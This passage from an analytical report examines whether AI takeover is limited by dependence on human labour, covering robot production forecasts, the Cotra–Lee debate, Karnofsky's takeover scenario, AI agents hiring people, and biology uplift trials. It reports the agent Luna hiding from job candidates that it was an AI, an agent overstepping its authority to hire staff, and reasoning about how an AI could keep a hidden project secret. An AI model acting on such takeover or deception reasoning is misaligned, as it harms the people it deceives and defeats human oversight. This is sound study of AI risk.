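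Playground projects that if the recent pace continued for a year, the top model would complete about nine in ten of those hardest tasks, at roughly 3 minutes and $12 each. If progress fell back to the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter. The gap between these projections shows how uncertain even a twelve-month forecast is. The faster trend covers only three months, and much of the jump came from two language models that appeared within eight days of each other. Models built specially for robots have stayed on the slower path. Playground suggests that AI companies have started training their language models specifically for robot use, which would explain why the newest ones handle robots much better than would be expected from their coding scores, but its data can't confirm this.

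This evidence suggests that robots are improving. Someone who judged them by the August 2026 benchmarks would have underestimated them by November. But no test so far has shown a humanoid doing varied physical work for weeks at a cost that competes with a person's wage, which Brooks said was more than ten years away.

### How long would it take to build enough robots?

Good robots would not replace people until there were a lot of them. Cotra puts current production at roughly 10,000 humanoids a year, though elsewhere in the debate she says only that it is in the thousands or tens of thousands. If output starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, the total built after *n* years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1). This passes 100 million, the lower of two totals Lee mentions, after about 13 years, or around 2039. If output triples every year, the total is 10,000 × (3ⁿ − 1) ÷ 2, which passes 100 million after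 about 9 years, or around 2035.

Uncertainty about current production barely changes the timeline, which depends far more on the growth rate and the number of robots required. If factories now make 20,000 humanoids a year instead of 10,000, they would build a total of 100 million in about 12 years if output doubles every year, or about 8 if it triples. The table shows how many years it would take to build different totals, starting from 10,000 a year.

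| Growth in yearly output | 1 million robots | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 10 years | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| Doubling | 7 years | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Tripling | 5 years | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Steady doubling would produce about 10 million humanoids within a decade. Whether that is enough depends on what they have to do. Cotra thinks sustaining a reasonably large population of AI systems would take millions of robot bodies, while Lee is considering replacing human labour across the whole economy.

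Wear and tear has a fairly small effect on these dates. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts only two years, about three-quarters of all the robots ever built are still working at any time, because most of them are new. The number working then reaches 100 million only about five months after the number built does. But customers are unlikely to keep doubling their orders for a machine that soon breaks. Once growth stopped, factories would have to build 50 million robots a year to keep 100 million working.

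The calculation also assumes that today's humanoids are the start of the trend. Cotra asked Lee whether, if robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year, he would extrapolate as people do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he thinks it has not yet done so, because current humanoids are not good or durable enough to be the product that eventually sells in the millions. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the abilities expected of a human to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

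None of these totals applies to a small project. If a harmful project needs ten workers, the world already builds more than enough humanoid robots, and the only open question is what those robots can do. The limited supply of robots therefore protects us mainly against an AI system that needs to run an industrial economy.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for such an economy. At the start of 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI systems could probably go on living, growing and evolving for centuries.

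In the debate, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Like the critics of the RAND study, Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control while they still rely on people for important physical tasks, so neither forecast is a date for when the danger begins.

Her definition depends on what AI systems are doing as well as on what they can do. If robots could maintain power stations but people still did the work, the AI systems might not build and deploy enough robots before the electricity failed. Cotra expects the gap between capability and use to be short, because companies that make AI and chips will hurry to automate whatever they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee thinks the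 longest part of the process is getting from a working machine to widespread use. Sidewalk robots and self-driving taxis support his view so far, though neither industry had customers as rich or as impatient as AI companies are now.

The dates reflect a disagreement about why humanoid robots are not yet useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their software, in which case better AI models could suddenly make thousands of existing robots far more useful. Lee leans towards blaming their hardware. If that is right, weak hands and worn-out joints will keep limiting the robots even as their software improves.

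The tests of late 2026 mostly support Cotra on this point. In the Artificial Analysis test, every model controlled the same simulated body, yet the best model's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than the runner-up's. In another simulated contest, a robot had to lift a cooking pot with both hands. The models recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. When the instructions supplied the missing common sense, a hint about holding the handles, the same hands lifted the pot steadily.

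Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a more worrying gap of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. The models nearly always behaved safely when the researchers described a household situation in words, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this is not an everyday rate, but it suggests that robots could improve a lot without any change to the hardware.

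Lee's case has some support too. In the contest with the cooking pot, general-purpose models beat a specialised robot-control program at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than it at complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. Every model did badly with the dishwasher and the laundry, although better models may succeed with the same body. None of these tests measures durability or repair costs, which are half of his argument.

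Cotra's forecast also relies on AI systems speeding up their own development. In Planned Obsolescence, she later estimated that AI might be barely able to carry on AI research without people within a couple of years, and might contribute more to that research than people do a couple of years after that. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Most of the remaining work would then be building enough machines for them to operate. Someone who expects no such acceleration should expect self-sufficient AI considerably later than she does, even if they agree with her about robots.

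Cotra also mentions a route that doesn't involve humanoid robots: superintelligent AI could design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find some technology like this, but that it might take decades.

### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines, such as which settings prevent which fault, and much of this is not in any book. An AI system that had read everything written about making chips would still lack this unwritten knowledge, as the rest of humanity would in Lee's example. Biology laboratories may depend on the same kind of tacit knowledge.

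Cotra replies that AI systems won't have to start from the textbooks, because companies will already have trained them to do these jobs for profit. Cotra also argues that they may become so good at learning that they can read what has been written, do the work badly at first and improve through trial and error.

Her first reply depends on whether automating these jobs would be profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, thought it obviously would be, since America is short of people who can run chip factories. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but doubted that a shortage of workers was limiting production. He supposed that machines already did most of the routine tasks in a chip factory, and that people were there largely to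 fix the machines when they went wrong. A company would have fewer examples for training a robot to do these repairs than for training it to do the factory's other jobs.

Learning by trial and error would also be slow, because an advanced chip takes months to pass through a factory and an AI system might wait that long to find out whether an adjustment had worked. It would do much better if it had already spent years in the factory alongside the experts. Lee's thought experiment therefore applies more strongly to an AI that loses its human workers suddenly and early than to one that has been running the factories for some time.

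### The last 1% of the work

Even if robots could run the chip factories, Lee thinks people would still have to do many small jobs elsewhere, such as climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person would have to be there for the remaining 1%. These workers couldn't all live in one place, because the jobs are scattered around the world. So Lee said no when Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to keep millions of robots going.

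Cotra calls machines "adequate" in an industry when they can produce at least something without any human workers. Tractors and combine harvesters have transformed farming, but if nobody could do farm work tomorrow, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. The last 1% of tasks matters so much because production stops at the first job that only a person can do, even if machines can do nearly all the others.

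Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the last 1%. Programmers once automated intellectual work one task at a time, starting with tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Language models then learned to code, write essays, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, because they were trained on a wide range of material. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern, so nobody would need to build a special robot for every odd job in a Chilean mine.

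Lee weakens his own argument somewhat by granting that the world could change to suit the robots. He says a large supply of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. An AI system planning to do without people could also rebuild equipment that is hard for robots to use, but it would need workers or capable robots to do it.

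### Signs to watch for, and how many people AI still needs

The two largely agree about what evidence would change their minds. Cotra would like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make. She would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easily people can repair them. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

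Cotra and Lee disagree about whether specialised machines bring AI closer to self-sufficiency. Cotra would count it as progress if machines of any kind took over more of the work in chip factories and power stations. Lee expects that to happen anyway, with a person left to do whatever the specialised machines can't, so only humanoids would persuade him that people were becoming unnecessary. Stagnation would have lengthened Cotra's forecast, and the results of autumn 2026 count against it. But those results include little of the evidence on cost and repair that would shorten Lee's forecast.

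Cotra most wants a count of how many people AI systems still depend on. She proposes mapping everything that goes into producing and running these systems, from mines to power plants, and asking how many of the people involved could die today without affecting the AI. She guesses that tens of millions of people are now necessary, but nobody has done the research to check this. The answer also depends on who is counted, since the people who feed the miners, for instance, are arguably part of the system too.

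If an AI system needed tens of millions of human workers to keep running and wanted to get rid of most of humanity, it would have to keep something like the workforce of a large country alive and cooperative. By Lee's reasoning, this constraint could last for decades. But it can fail before the number of workers needed reaches zero. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of people whom the AI had coerced, or who had willingly changed sides, could be enough to keep it running.

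## Could an AI get people to do the physical work for it?

An AI system would need robots less if it could pay, persuade or deceive people into doing its physical work. This is the main reply to the argument that the need for human labour limits what AI systems can do. In 2026, AI agents hired people for small, ordinary jobs. It is harder to say whether an agent could direct a large, dangerous project without anybody stopping it.

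### Hundreds of millions of workers without bodies

Holden Karnofsky set out the reply in his 2022 essay on Cold Takes. He considers only whether AI systems could overthrow humanity, not whether they would want to. He imagines systems that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and argues that they would be dangerous in large enough numbers, even if they were not far cleverer than people.

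Karnofsky takes his numbers from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated that training such a system would take roughly 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy would take roughly 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. He points out that this many copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and use it to rent more computers to run more copies.

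The result depends heavily on how much compute training takes. If training took 10^27 operations and the compute needed to run each copy stayed the same, the same calculation would give only about 300,000 copies, which is comparable to the workforce of a very large company but not enough to rival humanity.

All these workers would be doing intellectual work. Karnofsky argues that they could be dangerous even without bodies, because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. Human allies could also help them avoid being switched off. He thinks a large enough population of AI systems could then develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilisation.

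### Permits, deliveries and suspicious engineers

Timothy B. Lee had read Karnofsky's essay but was not persuaded by that last step. In the discussion under his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, he supposes the AI has a trillion dollars and a virtual workforce equal to a million people, then asks what it would do with them.

An AI could not simply hire people to build factories for killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory is for. The AI would struggle to find enough workers with the right skills. Those it found would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. If it chose a deserted island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Lee thinks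 small workshops around the world might stay secret, but they could produce only small arms, and winning a global war takes heavy equipment.

Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't. But if anyone other than a state tried to build a first-rate military, he expects governments would notice and stop them long before they became a global threat.

Some of these obstacles are much bigger than others. A single human ally could meet the local officials. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that money would not be much of a problem either. That reader could earn a living from remote jobs and use the pay to hire people in cities they would never visit. The reader also expected strong commercial pressure against any rule that stopped AI systems from spending money. It is much harder to buy the silence of thousands of engineers who understand what they are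 building.

An AI might persuade people to do work they wouldn't do for money. One reader doubted that software's reliance on people to act in the physical world is a safe limit, since many people already act on false beliefs, as when a crowd stormed the US Capitol on January 6. Another replied that software might not be able to start such a movement from scratch, because true believers mostly run these movements themselves and the social experience holds them together, but then conceded that a bot could easily have started the QAnon conspiracy theory. Even if AI systems could start mass movements, the movements would be poor cover for a secret project because their members talk about them constantly.

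Karnofsky expects people to create huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, to use them throughout the economy, and possibly to let them control large numbers of robots and weapons. This wouldn't require a secret project. Officials would approve the factories, and the workers would see nothing unusual to report. He guesses there would be some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to succeed together.

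Lee's objection is strong against a hidden army, but it doesn't apply to one that people build openly and put under AI control. His advice to keep people in control of the physical world would deal with that danger, but only if people followed it.

### A marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. It suggests errands such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package, and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Most of its growth seems to have come at the start. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and 776,000 by July, when JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn't Ready* (2026) described the site.

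However, there is little record of people doing the jobs. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through channels designed for software, although people can use those channels too. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, so there was no shortage of willing workers. Thirty-seven listings were labelled "completed", but only two of those had a worker on record.

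The German newspaper Die Zeit apparently found even less activity. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, a researcher downloaded the platform's data in February and found that every profile showed zero bookings and that more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the two completed listings. An agent can either book a worker directly or post a listing and wait for applications, and the zeros may cover only direct bookings.

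WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried working for the agents. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent approached him even though he asked for only $5 an hour, so he applied for tasks himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. After two days he had earned nothing.

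Most of this evidence comes from the platform's first weeks, and business may have improved since. *RentAHuman*, the company's own profile on the website of its start-up investor, Y Combinator, mentions live projects including an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies, but gives no total of completed jobs. It also lists work recording household chores to train robots. Like the factory workers in the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion, people who take such jobs are helping to build machines that could later operate without them.

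So far, the clearest evidence of abuse on the platform involves people. Mehta and Deshkumar tested simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings for fraud and other abuse, with one false positive. They found direct evidence of human operators with harmful aims, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting in ways their owners had not approved. For example, some listings seemed to come from a coding assistant, but they could not rule out that a person was behind them.

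The workers would have had even more trouble telling the difference. The platform's records described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Workers also saw only a description of the task, not its purpose. This matters more for the bottleneck than the tiny number of completed jobs, which could grow quickly. But one-off errands are still a long way from a project that needs hundreds of specialists to work together for months.

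### AI managers with human staff

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has tried something closer to ordinary management. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had yet made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

One of these agents ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the shop expanded from San Francisco to New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and the agent had to check with a person before it bought anything.

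The agent's one attempt at recruitment in this account went poorly. After an employee reported shoplifting, the agent asked them to become its security officer and began to negotiate pay. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for its AI chief executive, and the agent ended up announcing that a human employee had won that job. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training the models to be helpful left them too eager to please. An agent that outsiders can persuade this easily would have trouble running a conspiracy.

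In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers, whose legal employer is Andon Labs. That month, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna was handling stock, prices and suppliers while people greeted customers and restocked the shelves. In this report's terms, Luna was the operator, its staff were the assemblers, and Andon Labs was still the director because it had chosen the aim.

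According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Luna's task was only to run a shop, so an AI system can have a reason to mislead the people who work for it even without a sinister goal.

Luna was worse at managing its staff than at hiring them. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna took weeks to act because it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs had to remind it. Pandey (2026) notes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed Luna's decision to fire the worker and carried it out. However, Lukas Petersson, one of the founders of Andon Labs, describes the company's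 businesses as having no human decision-makers.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a September report by SFGate, describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. A café in Stockholm run by another Andon Labs agent had a much better start, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

These experiments show that an AI agent can find, interview and hire willing people for ordinary work, but they fall far short of a large hidden project. Luna managed only two full-time workers, a human company stood behind every contract, and journalists could walk in. Its worst failures were in memory and judgement. Those failures offer little reassurance about the next ten years, because better software might fix them well before robots can do fine manual tasks such as closing a ziplock bag.

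Agents can also spend money without employing anyone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents haggled over goods on behalf of people. One agent, whose owner had said it could buy itself a present for under $5, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots can make purchases through accounts their users connect. Users can normally see what these agents buy, so supplying a hidden project this way would be hard, at least while users check.

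### How many people can keep a secret?

Lee's objection depends on somebody reporting the project, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how likely that is. Suppose *n* people know enough to report it, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 69 people.

The model also assumes that one report is enough to stop the project. If the authorities act on only one report in ten, each person's chance of stopping it is 0.1%, and the chance that the project survives is 0.999ⁿ.

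| People who know | Chance that nobody reports it | Chance that it survives if authorities act on one report in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The chance that someone reports the project also grows with time. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it every year, 100 people have only about a 0.7% chance of all keeping quiet for five years. Lee's robot army would need thousands of skilled workers for years, so someone would almost certainly report it. If only ten people understood a project, probably none of them would report it.

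The 1% figure is invented, and people's decisions are not really independent. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, and one person's report may encourage others or frighten them into silence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group is so loyal or so scared that none of its members would talk. The chance of silence is then at least 10%, whatever the group's size. For a group of 1,000, that is thousands of times higher than in the simple model.

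A bigger weakness is that *n* includes only people who know what is going on, because unwitting workers have nothing to report. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, and most of them did not know what they were making. Some who did know passed secrets to the Soviet Union, but this did not stop the project because the Soviet government could not shut it down.

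The Manhattan Project is only partly a counterexample to Lee, though, since he was talking about projects that no state supports. The US government didn't have to hide the factories from its own planning officials, and it could punish people who talked. A private group or a rogue AI would have neither advantage unless a government helped it. Its workers would also be free to question odd tasks and mention them to others, even if they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

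Human conspirators have the same problem, though their accomplices may be more loyal. People have followed human leaders out of faith, patriotism and family loyalty, and nobody knows whether many would feel the same about a machine. An AI that hid behind a human leader, however, might benefit from the loyalty of that person's followers.

AI could also reduce the number of people who need to know what a project is for. Planners, accountants and engineers are among the most likely to understand its purpose, and Karnofsky's workers without bodies could do much of their work. Replacing 90 of 100 informed people with software would raise the chance that nobody reports the project from 37% to 90%. This would help a human director as much as an AI pursuing its own goals, provided the software did not refuse and nobody was monitoring it.

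## How much does AI help people who want to do physical harm?

A person who wants to cause a catastrophe has hands to do the physical work, and might need an AI system only for advice. How dangerous that advice is depends on how much of the work is knowing what to do and how much is being able to do it. Biology has the best evidence on this, because researchers have measured how much AI helps people in the laboratory as well as at a desk.

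Researchers measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they already have, usually the internet. In an uplift trial, they randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use AI. Random assignment should make the groups similar in other ways, so a large difference between their results probably comes from the AI. Comparing AI with the internet matters because even a perfectly correct chatbot provides no uplift if a search engine would have led the same person to the same answer.

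### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an uplift trial from June to August 2025. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site describes it as the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the full results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

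The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, using a harmless virus in tasks that stood in for making a dangerous one. Their only laboratory training was in safety. They received a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it and which supplies to use.

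Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial measured how much they could help a beginner rather than the help an ordinary customer would get. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

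The AI group had higher success rates than the internet group on four of the trial's five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was on one of the core tasks, where 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their pooled estimate, calculated after they saw the results, is that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely.

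Forecasters had expected a bigger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
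| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. People who have done something for years may forget how hard it was at first. However, Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. Learning the result made the forecasters only slightly less worried about a major outbreak.

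### What the trial could have missed

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant that about 12% of the AI group finished.

The participants were also not very good at using AI. They had four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one. But heavier AI users did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, so more practice might not have helped much.

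In other ways the trial was easier than real life. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But a determined person outside the trial could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. A researcher who helped run the trial writes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's real-world effect (METR, 2026).

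The trial's most obvious limitation is the age of its models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and all the models participants used are now more than a year old. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial yet. The original cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR would like to see two such trials a year, and considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Earlier trials of hands-on work were tiny. One at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared access to an AI reasoning model with access to the internet alone, using ten employees with no laboratory experience. The results tended to favour AI, but ten people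 are far too few to show whether the difference was real.

### Beginners at a computer

AI helped novices much more when they only had to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several AI models did better than those with only the internet on seven of eight sets of problems.

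Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The effect is large, though novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The paper summarises the benefit as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

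Novices using AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts averaged 22%. The experts had the internet but no AI, and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some novices must have rejected correct answers or failed to ask for them. About 90% of the novices gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, although the safeguards may still have stopped some of them.

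The exception among the eight sets was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone received the key paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the benefit of AI, because participants no longer had to find the information. If so, AI helps people least when they already have the right document.

If AI had multiplied the odds of success in Active Site's laboratory trial by 4.16, as it did in this study's computer tasks, about 23% of the AI group, or 17 people, would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting even a threefold increase in the odds, so low statistical power can't easily explain a gap that large. The comparison is crude because the two studies set different tasks and used different people, but it is good evidence that AI helped less with laboratory work than with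 computer work.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, since hands-on skills are hard to learn through a text conversation. If that is the full explanation, better models won't help much until they also have better ways of showing people what to do.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and with RAND, found another explanation when they reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). One of the core tasks began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at a computer. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that point chose correctly, but only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed at the physical work.

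Many people had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Another four chose the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the rate calculated from the original records.

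Bad advice from the AI models was partly to blame. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so poor manual skill was probably a problem too. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case correct advice would have helped the others less than the 41% success rate suggests.

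Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about takes years. They think biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American universities awarded in 2022, and the roughly 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, who enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

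Active Site's trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the internet group succeeded at one core task that experts had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. But students and competitors normally have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes. And only five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, so learning each skill within weeks doesn't mean someone can combine several of them.

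Beginners, like robots, are less likely to finish a job the more stages it has. Suppose a job has ten stages and a beginner has a 70% chance of getting through each one. The chance of finishing is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 75%, the chance of finishing doubles to about 6%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about two people would finish without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily be luck. So AI could help a little at almost every stage, as it apparently did in Active Site's trial, without any visible effect on how many people finished.

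The same arithmetic is less reassuring about future models. If beginners had a 90% chance of passing each stage, more than a third would finish. Modest improvements can therefore barely change the final success rate for a while and then raise it a lot, which is a reason to track the intermediate steps in future trials as well as the final success rate.

Automated laboratories might eventually let people avoid much of the manual work. Scientific American describes an AI-driven system that ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had made one laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Laboratory machines mostly move liquids between standard containers, which doesn't require the dexterity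 of a human hand, so this kind of automation could arrive long before a general-purpose robot. But professional scientists with good facilities ran these projects. A beginner would need to own expensive machines or rent time on someone else's, and the owner could review the request and refuse it.

### Biologists with doctorates

Beginners are the easiest to recruit for a trial, but they may not be the most dangerous users. Someone with years of laboratory experience already has the practical skills and can recognise some of a model's bad advice. Anthropic has tested how much its models help experienced people with planning, and publishes the results in system cards, the documents it releases with new models.

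Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 by asking biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons to write a complete plan for producing a virus in the laboratory. Six had only the internet, ten used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview. Each had 16 hours. Graders checked every plan for 18 flaws, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Plans written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from the internet group, but nobody produced a complete plan. The Mythos Preview plans contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and the best had two. Five attempts by the AI working without a person averaged 4.0, so the biologists added little.

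A plan with four fatal errors still fails, so the improvement from seven would not have made anyone succeed. But the number of errors is falling, and a biologist could find and correct some of them in the laboratory. Anthropic also says that even a perfect plan would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, did much better in a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to design a way to protect crops from an invented disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans, which the pairs produced in 16 hours, would have taken an average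 of 72.5 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few to show that AI makes specialists unnecessary. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did score slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists' advantage came from noticing small technical problems that the model had missed.

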